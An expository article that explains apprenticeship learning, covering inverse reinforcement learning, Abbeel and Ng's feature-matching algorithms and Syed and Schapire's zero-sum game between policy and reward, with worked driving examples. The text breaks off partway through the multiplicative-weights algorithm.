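# Apprenticeship learning as a game between policy and reward, and generative adversarial imitation learning

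## Learning behaviour from demonstrations when no reward is given

In apprenticeship learning, also called imitation learning or learning from demonstration, a machine learning system (the learner) learns how to behave by observing an expert, without any numerical score that separates good behaviour from bad. The expert is whoever or whatever produced the demonstrations, and need not be perfect. One family of methods treats the problem as a game between two players, in which one chooses the learner's behaviour and the other chooses the scoring rule under which that behaviour scores worst relative to the expert's.

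In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving, the standard example, to explain why a reward may be missing. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. To turn this into a reward function, someone would have to weight each concern exactly and decide, for instance, how many lane changes are as bad as one second of tailgating. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down such a function with confidence. They granted that the goal may be easy to state in English, suggesting "personal happiness", but a program needs a number for every traffic situation.

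Chess has an obvious scoring rule, in which a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rawat and Rust (2026) recall in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that programs that played against themselves under this rule became stronger than any human. Cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has no equally obvious rule, so engineers usually adjust the score by hand until the machine does roughly what they wanted. This is slow because, as Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, behaviour is quite sensitive to how the score is written. It is simpler to demonstrate the task, as driving instructors do when they take the wheel to show a pupil how to drive.

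### States, actions, policies and value

The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. For a car, the state might include its lane and the positions of the cars around it. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, which ran at ten steps per second, had five actions: steer into one of three lanes, or drive off the road to the left or right. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" means. The distribution $p_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state.

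A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The weights over all steps, including the current one, sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this example.

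The value of a policy is the discounted total of reward that it earns on average:

$$V_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The average is over the random starting state and transitions, and any randomness in the policy. The subscript $R$ matters because the same policy can have a high value under one reward function and a low value under another.

### Occupancy: how often a policy visits each situation

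There is a second way to compute value, which separates what the policy does from how the reward function scores it. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

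Suppose a car starts in the left lane, moves to the right lane at the first step and stays there forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The pair "left lane, move right" occurs once, at full weight, so its occupancy is 1. The pair "right lane, stay" occurs at every later step, so its occupancy is $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$. All other pairs have occupancy 0. The occupancies sum to 10, and dividing each by 10 would give probabilities.

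Value is then the sum of reward times occupancy:

$$V_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

This formula differs from the earlier one only in the order of addition. The earlier formula adds up the rewards one time step at a time. This one first adds up the discounted time that the policy spends on each state-action pair, which gives the occupancy measure, and then weights each pair's reward by that total. Suppose the lane change loses 1 point and each step in the right lane earns half a point. With occupancies of 1 and 9, the value is $1 \times (-1) + 9 \times 0.5 = 3.5$. If each step in the right lane loses 0.2 points instead, the value is $-1 - 1.8 = -2.8$, which can be calculated without running the car again.

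Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The total occupancy of a state has to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from other pairs:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s', a)\, \rho(s', a).$$

In the example, the right lane has starting probability 0 and receives flow from the lane change (1) and from staying put (9), which gives $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, as it should. Any non-negative table that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, and anyone can read the policy off it by dividing the occupancy of each action by the total for its state. For finite sets of states and actions, Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier theorem of Syed and colleagues that this match between policies and occupancy measures is one to one. (They write costs where others write rewards; a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.)

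Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function of states and actions. A learner can therefore match an expert's value by matching the expert's occupancy measure, without knowing the reward function.

### From a reward to a policy, and from demonstrations to a policy

Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and returns a policy with high value under it. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) gives the example of a car on an obstacle course. The car drives at random at first, losing reward when it hits an obstacle and gaining reward when it crosses the finish line. After many trials it reaches the line with few collisions, although no one has specified which way it should steer.

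*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), divides algorithms that learn from experience without building a model of the environment into two groups. Value-based methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate some way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward $r$ it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the best action in the next state $s'$. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy optimisation methods adjust the policy directly. They run the current policy, measure the reward from each run, and change the policy's parameters to make the actions in well-rewarded runs more likely.

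Seen from outside, both do the same job:

$$\mathrm{RL}(R) \in \arg\max_{\pi} V_R(\pi).$$

At least one deterministic policy always attains this maximum in a finite process, a fact that Syed and Schapire use in their analysis of the game. In practice the algorithms only approximate the maximum, and they cannot start without $R$.

When no reward is given, the learner has to rely on demonstrations. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a survey of self-driving systems, divides the ways of using them into two main types, behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning.

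Behavioural cloning is supervised learning of the expert's action in each demonstrated state. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, from 1989, is the classic case. As *An Invitation to Imitation*, a textbook chapter, recounts, Pomerleau drove a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle, recorded pairs of coarse camera images and steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. For a policy that gives probabilities, training on $N$ demonstrated pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ amounts to minimising

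$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

which rewards the network for putting high probability on what the expert did. The method needs neither a reward function nor any driving by the learner during training. Its weakness is that a good fit does not guarantee good driving, since, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, small errors can carry the system into situations that the demonstrations never covered.

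Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for an expert whose behaviour is optimal, and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward function is appealing because it can apply to situations outside the demonstrations. A reward for keeping one's distance applies on any road, and reinforcement learning can turn it into a policy there, whereas a record of one drive is of little use on another day because the traffic is different. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of, in which a team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved a global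 measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

The contest between a policy and a scoring rule is a two-player zero-sum game, the oldest kind studied in game theory, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. A matrix $G$ describes a finite game of this kind. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

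Matching pennies is one of the smallest such games. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins 1 from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins 1 from Even if they differ.

| Even's winnings | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even: tails | −1 | +1 |

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, and it works poorly here because whoever moves second can see the other player's choice and win. If Odd knows that Even will play heads, Odd plays tails and wins. Tails is then Odd's best response, meaning a strategy that does as well as possible against the other player's strategy. If Odd has to commit first, Even wins by the same reasoning.

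A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the pure strategies. Suppose Even plays heads with probability $p$. Even then wins $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average against heads, and $1 - 2p$ against tails. An opponent who knows $p$ will choose whichever is smaller, which leaves Even with $-|2p-1|$. Even does best by setting $p = 1/2$, for an average payment of 0. The same calculation for Odd gives the same result. Knowing the other player's probabilities is then no longer an advantage, though knowing how the coin will actually land would be.

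Von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If $p$ and $q$ stand for the mixed strategies of the row and column players, the minimax theorem states that

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^{\top} G q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^{\top} G q.$$

The row player commits first on the left side, and the column player commits first on the right. The left side is never larger than the right, because moving second is never a disadvantage. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, and the amount they share is called the value of the game. A pair of strategies that attains this value is an equilibrium, or saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

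The value of the game need not be 0, and the best strategy need not mix heads and tails equally. If Even wins 3 points instead of 1 when both coins show heads, each player's best strategy is to play heads one time in three, and Even wins a third of a point per round on average. Even plays heads less often than before, although heads now carries the bigger prize, because if Even kept playing heads half the time, Odd could always play tails and reduce Even's average winnings to 0.

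Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, gave a simple proof of the minimax theorem using a learning procedure. One player repeats the game many times and, after each round, shifts probability towards the options that would have done well so far. Over many rounds, the player's average result comes close to that of the best single option in hindsight, which is enough to prove that the two sides of the equation are equal. The procedure also finds approximately optimal strategies for the game.

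The theorem also applies when the options are whole policies instead of coins. A mixed strategy is then a mixed policy, in which the learner draws one policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. Its value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the policies in the mixture. The payoff, which is the sum of reward times occupancy, also has the form the theorem requires, because it is linear in the occupancy measure when the reward is fixed and linear in the reward when the policy is fixed.

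The reason for bringing in an opponent at all is caution. Syed observes that a player who prepares for a perfectly adversarial opponent runs no risk of being too optimistic about how that opponent will behave. A learner on the highway has a similar reason to be careful. Suppose that some true reward function $R^*$ measures how well it drives, and write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. The imitation gap,

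$$V_{R^*}(\pi_E) - V_{R^*}(\pi),$$

is the expert's value minus the learner's under that reward. It is positive when the learner drives worse than the expert and negative when it drives better, which is possible if the expert has faults. The learner cannot calculate the gap, because it has only the demonstrations and no access to $R^*$. It can still ask how large the gap would be under the least favourable reward function that it is prepared to consider, and choose its policy with that one in mind. Can a learner do as well as the expert by a standard that it is never told?

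## Matching the expert's average features

A learner can match the expert by a standard that nobody has told it, provided that its designer knows what the standard depends on. Abbeel and Ng assumed that a designer can list the things that matter in driving, such as collisions and the choice of lane, without being able to say how much each one matters. Every item on the list is a feature, a number between 0 and 1 that a program can compute from the state. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of all $k$ features in state $s$, the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

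$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w^*_i\, \phi_i(s).$$

The learner knows the features but not the weights $w^*$. A positive weight means that a feature is desirable, and a negative weight means that it should be avoided. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be any function of the state. If every pair of state and action had its own feature, every reward function would be a weighted sum of the features. But $k$ would then be very large, and the guarantees below weaken as $k$ grows.

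### Feature expectations and the gap in value

When the reward is a weighted sum, the weights can move outside the average in the formula for value:

$$V_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. It condenses the occupancy measure into $k$ numbers that determine the policy's value under every reward of this form. Multiplying these totals by $1-\gamma$ gives per-step averages between 0 and 1. A mixed policy's feature expectations are the weighted average of its components' feature expectations.

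The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, by adding up the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging over demonstrations. Demonstrations are finite, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ everything after step 44 adds less than 0.1 to a total that can reach 10.

Suppose now that the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. For any allowed weights $w$,

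$$|V_R(\pi) - V_R(\pi_E)| = |w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w\|_2\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le 1 \cdot \epsilon.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because a vector's length, $\|w\|_2$, is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1 here. The bound holds for all allowed weights, including the true ones, so the learner doesn't need to find the true weights.

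For example, suppose driving is described by two features, speed and safety, and a car can drive in three ways or in any mixture of them. The average features per step are as follows.

| | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast driving | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Cautious driving | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Poor driving | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The expert | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Poor driving falls short of the expert by 0.3 in speed and 0.4 in safety, a distance of $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. The expert's lead is therefore at most 0.5 per step under any allowed reward, though the true maximum is 0.4, for a reward that counts only safety. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in general the worst reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap, so the largest single gap is a tighter bound than the distance.

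### The max-margin algorithm

The task is now to find a policy with feature expectations close to $\mu_E$. Abbeel and Ng do this by alternating between choosing weights and learning a policy:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations, for example by running it in a simulator.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over the best of the policies found so far. This lead is the margin $t = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \min_j\, w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ belongs to the $j$-th policy.
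3. Stop if $t \le \epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning with the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$, add the resulting policy and its feature expectations to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, since it looks for a reward that would explain why the expert did not behave like any of the policies on the list. It is also the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from both. Here one group is the single point $\mu_E$, the other is the learner's points, and $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Standard software can therefore solve it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the classifier literally, as something that tells the expert from the learner and that the next policy has to fool.

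When the algorithm stops, no allowed reward separates the expert from the whole list by more than $\epsilon$. So whatever the true weights are, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert. Which one depends on the weights, which are still unknown. A person can examine the policies and pick one, and needs to examine at most $k+1$ of them. Alternatively, a program can find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to $\mu_E$. These will be within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$, so the bound on value applies to the mixture.

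A mixed policy is an odd sort of driver, reckless on one trip and timid on the next. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to replace it with a single ordinary policy of equal value. If $\lambda_j$ is the probability of policy $j$ and $\rho_j$ its occupancy measure, the replacement is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\, \rho_j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \sum_j \lambda_j\, \rho_j(s,a')}.$$

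A mixture of policies can be converted into a single policy by averaging their action probabilities in each state, with each policy weighted by its probability in the mixture times how often it visits that state. The new policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, and therefore the same feature expectations.

### The projection version

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that needs no support vector machine. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses the difference $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$ as the weights. Reinforcement learning with this reward gives a new policy with feature expectations $\mu_{\text{new}}$. The algorithm then moves $\bar\mu$ along the straight line towards $\mu_{\text{new}}$, to the point on that line nearest the expert:

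$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu), \qquad \alpha = \frac{(\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu) \cdot (\mu_E - \bar\mu)}{\|\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu\|_2^2}.$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is also the share of the new policy in the updated mixture.

If the example starts from poor driving, the first weights are $(0.5, 0.5) - (0.2, 0.1) = (0.3, 0.4)$. Under this reward, cautious driving scores $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, fast driving 0.35 and poor driving 0.10, so reinforcement learning returns cautious driving. On the line from poor to cautious driving, the point nearest the expert is 54% of the way along, at about $(0.254, 0.531)$. Its distance to the expert is 0.25, down from 0.50 for poor driving.

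The next weights are about $(0.246, -0.031)$. Fast driving now scores 0.215 and the other two styles 0.046 each, so fast driving joins the mixture with a share of 32%. The new point is about $(0.461, 0.425)$, and the distance falls to 0.08.

The second set of weights penalises safety because the mixture had become slightly safer than the expert, at 0.531 against 0.5. Nothing in the example suggests that the expert dislikes safety. One round later the weights are about $(0.039, 0.075)$, so safety counts about twice as much as speed. The weights give the direction in which the learner still differs from the expert, so they change whenever the learner does. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, and that its guarantee depends only on matching the feature expectations.

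### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations

Each round brings the learner closer for a geometric reason. The new policy is the best one for the current reward, so it scores at least as high as the expert. This places it level with the expert or beyond, as seen from $\bar\mu$ in the direction $w$, and a line drawn towards it has to pass nearer to the expert than $\bar\mu$ is. While the distance is still above $\epsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k / (k + (1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon^2)}$. From this Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

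$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds, where $O$ hides a constant factor. The number of states does not appear in the bound, though every round contains a complete reinforcement learning problem, and that gets harder as the states multiply.

Fifteen years later, *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) identified the projection version as a method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a function over a convex set. Here the function is the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, and the set contains all achievable feature expectations. The corners of the set correspond to deterministic policies. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is far too many to list. But the Frank–Wolfe method only needs the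 corner that lies farthest in a given direction, and reinforcement learning can find it.

The connection removes the logarithm from the bound and also suggested an improvement. After the two rounds above, poor driving still makes up 31% of the mixture, while an exact match needs only 18%. The original method can reduce that share only by adding more of the other policies. Zahavy and colleagues added "away steps", which take probability directly off a policy that no longer helps. The number of rounds then grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, at a rate that depends on the shape of the set. In a small gridworld and a driving simulator, the modified method came closer to the expert in the same number of rounds.

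Demonstrations are the other cost, since the learner only has an estimate of $\mu_E$. For the policy to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, Abbeel and Ng show that it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. With 64 features, a tolerance of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, this comes to about 100,000. Syed and Schapire later proved a bound for their own algorithm without the factor $k$ in front, and they believe that it holds for the projection version too. In the same case it asks for about 14,000.

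Even the smaller figure is very pessimistic. When Brown and Niekum ran the projection algorithm on 200 random 9-by-9 gridworlds, the later bound guaranteed a gap in value of no more than 142.59 with one demonstration and 47.53 with nine, although no two policies in the task can differ by more than 10. Their own method, which estimates which rewards are likely given the demonstrations, put the gap below 0.94 after one demonstration. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee a gap that small. The new guarantee is of a different kind, because it assumes that the demonstrator mostly chooses good actions and covers only 95% of the probability over possible rewards given the demonstrations, omitting the 5% where the gap would be largest. The new bound held in 98% of the trials.

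### The gridworld and the highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its moves went in a random direction instead. About one region in ten had a reward of random size. The learner had one feature per region and watched an expert that followed the optimal policy. When the learner knew the expert's feature expectations exactly, the two versions of the algorithm converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster.

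The more telling test varied the number of demonstrations and compared the algorithm with direct copying. One copying method repeated the expert's action in any cell where the expert had been observed and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned a single rule of action for each region, which was too crude to ever reach the expert's level. The new algorithm came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed. It had only 64 averages to estimate, while the first copying method needed examples of the expert's action in 16,384 cells. But the comparison favoured the algorithm, which was given an exact model of the grid and so could plan a route through cells that no demonstration had covered. It was also scored by the best policy on its final list, and identifying that policy requires either the true reward or a human judge.

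In the second experiment, a car travelled at 25 metres per second on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic. Fifteen features recorded the car's distance from the nearest car in the same lane and which lane it was in, counting the ground on either side of the road as lanes. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the authors then chose a policy by inspection. The table gives the discounted share of time that the expert and the learner spent in collisions and in the right lane, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

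| Style | Collisions: expert, learner | Right lane: expert, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.598, 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117, 0.133 | 0.470, 0.576 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.706, 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.060, 0.057 | 0.291, 0.267 | +0.108 |
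| Middle lane, ignoring cars | 0.060, 0.054 | 0.000, 0.000 | +0.009 |

The learner reproduced every style recognisably. Nobody had written down a true reward for any of them, so there was no score to report. Most of the weights make sense, since the weight on collisions is negative for the careful drivers and positive for the aggressive ones. But the weights can mislead. In the last row, the driver in the middle lane was indifferent to other cars, yet the weight on collisions came out slightly positive.

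### When the features mislead

The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of them, the learner's possible loss grows in proportion to the largest approximation error in any state. An imperfect match can also be misleading, because the distance weights all features equally. Brown and Niekum simulated a similar highway and recorded one safe demonstration, in which the car changed lanes at random and hit nobody. They compared three policies with this demonstration. The largest gap in any feature was 5.51 for a policy that also hit nobody but preferred the right lane, 4.11 for one that tried to hit cars, and 1.93 for one that ignored them. The only safe policy ranked last because a car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so the difference in lane choice outweighed dozens of crashes.

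Later work has tried to learn the features instead of having a designer choose them. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to produce the features while the learner practises. As in the projection version, the weights are the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's, but the method adjusts the policy a little at a time instead of solving a whole reinforcement learning problem in each round. On ten simulated movement tasks, it learned from a single demonstration of the expert's states, without its actions, and its average score was 16% higher than that of competing methods. Performance still depended on the features. Those trained to predict the next state worked best, and random ones did well on the four-legged robot but poorly on the other bodies. *Matching Features, Not Tokens*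 (2026) applies the same principle to language models, matching the average features of whole passages of generated text to those of the training data.

### Copying the expert's faults

Matching has a drawback even with perfect features and unlimited demonstrations, as the example of the three driving styles shows. Once the max-margin version has all three styles on its list, it can match the expert exactly by driving fast with probability 4/11, cautiously with probability 5/11 and poorly with probability 2/11. The average speed is then $(4 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.2)/11 = 0.5$, and the average safety is also 0.5.

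The car therefore drives poorly on two trips out of eleven, although fast and cautious driving were both available throughout. Choosing between those two with equal probability would give 0.6 for speed and 0.55 for safety, better than the expert on both. But the algorithm measures distance from the expert, so it would count this improvement as an error of 0.11. That is larger than the error of the mixture that projection reached after two rounds, in which the car drove poorly almost a third of the time.

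Syed and Schapire observe that matching the expert's average features keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert as well as from doing much worse. Arbital makes the same point about "every linearly measurable quirk" of a demonstration. The drawback arises because the algorithm allows feature weights of either sign, so it can't assume that extra safety is a gain. A learner that assumed this could not have imitated the driver who set out to hit other cars. A designer who is willing to say in advance which features are good can ask for a one-sided guarantee, under which the learner does at least as well as the expert and can do better.

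## The zero-sum game between policy and reward

Syed and Schapire obtained such a guarantee by changing which weights are possible. The true reward is still a weighted sum of known features, but the weights must now be nonnegative and sum to 1, and each feature may range from −1 to 1. The designer therefore has to fix the sign of every feature in advance. If faster driving is better, speed can be used as it is, while a count of collisions needs a minus sign. How much a collision matters compared with speed remains unknown, so Syed and Schapire let an opponent choose the weights that are worst for the learner.

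### The game and its matrix

The learner chooses a mixed policy $\psi$, and the reward player chooses the weights $w$. The learner wins its lead over the expert under those weights, so the game value is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\right], \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1.$$

If $\psi^*$ is an optimal strategy for the learner, then $V(\psi^*) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^*$ under the true reward, because the reward player could have chosen the true weights.

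The game matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy. Its entry

$$G(i,j) = \mu_i(\pi_j) - \mu_{E,i}$$

is the learner's lead in feature $i$ when it follows policy $j$. The payoff $w^{\top} G \psi$ is then a weighted average of the learner's leads in the separate features. An average is never smaller than its smallest term, so against a known $\psi$ the reward player does best to put all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst. The learner's task is to make its smallest lead as large as possible.

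For the three driving styles of the earlier example, the leads per step are as follows.

| Lead over the expert | Fast | Cautious | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Safety | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Poor driving is worse than cautious driving in both rows, so the learner never uses it. If the learner drives fast with probability $p$ and cautiously otherwise, its lead over the expert is $0.6p - 0.2$ in speed and $0.4 - 0.7p$ in safety. Raising $p$ increases the first and reduces the second, so the smaller lead is largest when the two are equal. This happens at $p = 6/13$, where both leads are $1/13$, or about 0.077. The same calculation for the reward player gives a weight of 7/13 on speed and 6/13 on safety. With these weights, fast and cautious driving each beat the expert by 1/13. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is the equilibrium, and the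 game value is 1/13 per step.

| Mixture | Fast | Cautious | Poor | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the expert | 4/11 | 5/11 | 2/11 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Half and half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Solution of the game | 6/13 | 7/13 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

The matching solution drives poorly on two trips out of eleven because only this mix reproduces the expert's averages exactly. The game gives no credit for being as bad as the expert, so its solution never drives poorly. Driving fast half the time would increase speed further, but it would lead the expert by only 0.05 in safety, and that would be its entire advantage under a reward that counted only safety.

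### Why the value is never negative

A negative game value would make the exercise pointless, since even an optimal learner might then do worse than the expert. The definition does not obviously rule this out. The learner has to commit itself before the reward player does, and it can only mix deterministic policies, whereas the expert may act at random. Syed and Schapire's proof begins with the minimax theorem, which lets the players swap places without changing the value:

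$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right] = \min_{w} \max_{\psi} \left[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \right].$$

On the right-hand side, the weights are chosen first. The learner then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the known reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$, for which some deterministic policy is optimal. An optimal policy earns at least as much as the expert's, so the maximum over $\psi$ is at least 0. This holds for every $w$, including the one that minimizes this maximum, so $v^* \ge 0$.

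Syed and colleagues later gave a shorter argument for a learner that may also use randomised policies directly. Such a learner could always adopt the expert's policy, whose lead is 0 under every reward.

On the right-hand side, the maximum over $\psi$ for given weights is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible policy, and $v^*$ is the smallest such shortfall over all allowed weights. So $v^*$ is 0 if the expert is optimal under at least one allowed reward, and positive otherwise. Equivalently, $v^*$ is positive when some mixed policy beats the expert on every feature. The expert in the example comes closest to optimal when speed has weight 7/13, where it scores 0.5 and the best policy scores 0.577. If the expert instead always drove at top speed, it would be optimal for the reward that counts only speed, even if it hit other cars, and the game value would be 0.

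### What happens when a sign is unknown

Sometimes a designer cannot tell whether a feature, such as driving in the right lane, is good or bad. In that case, Syed and Schapire include the feature twice, once as it is and once multiplied by −1, which has the same effect as letting its weight take either sign.

This forces an optimal learner to match the expert exactly in that respect. If it spent more time in the right lane than the expert, it would fall short by the same amount on the negated feature, and the reward player could make the payoff negative by putting all the weight there. But an optimal learner's payoff is never negative, so this cannot happen. The same argument rules out spending less time in the right lane. The reward player can then hold the payoff to 0 by putting all the weight on lane choice. One feature of unknown sign is enough to bring the game value down to 0, although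 the learner may still happen to do better than the expert on the others.

If the game includes each feature and its negative, plus a feature that is always 0 to take up unused weight, it covers all the rewards that Abbeel and Ng allowed. In the driving example, the only optimal mixture is then the one that matches the expert, so the learner again drives poorly on two trips out of eleven. The learner can do better than the expert only because the designer has specified whether more of each feature is better or worse.

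### Playing the game with multiplicative weights

The driving example has three columns and can be solved in a few lines of algebra. With 100 states and 5 actions, the matrix has $5^{100}$ columns, or roughly $10^{70}$. But it has only $k$ rows, and reinforcement learning can again find the best policy for any given weights.

If each player responds only to the other's last move, play can loop indefinitely, according to Arbital, and it does so in the driving example. When all the weight is on speed, the learner drives fast. The reward player then moves all the weight to safety, the learner switches to cautious driving, the weight moves back to speed, and so on. Averaging over the loop gives the half-and-half mixture, which is not optimal. In an older method called fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. This does approach the solution, but Syed notes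 that the classical theorem sets no limit on how long it takes.

Syed and Schapire instead adapted a method that Freund and Schapire had set out in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). It keeps the reward player's regret small. Regret is the difference between what the reward player paid on average and what it would have paid with the best fixed weights in hindsight. If $g_t(i)$ is the learner's lead in feature $i$ in round $t$, the average regret after $T$ rounds is

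$$\text{Regret}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \cdot g_t \;-\; \min_{w} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot g_t.$$

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Estimate $\mu_E$ from the demonstrations. Choose the number of rounds $T$ and set $\beta = 1/(1 + \sqrt{2 \ln k / T})$, which is less than 1. Start with $W_i = 1$ for every feature.
2. Divide each $W_i$ by the total of them all to get the weights $w_t$.
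3. Run reinforcement learning with the reward $w_t \cdot \phi(s)$ to get a policy $\pi_t$.
4. Compute the feature expectations of $\pi_t$, and from them its lead $g_t(i)$ in each feature.
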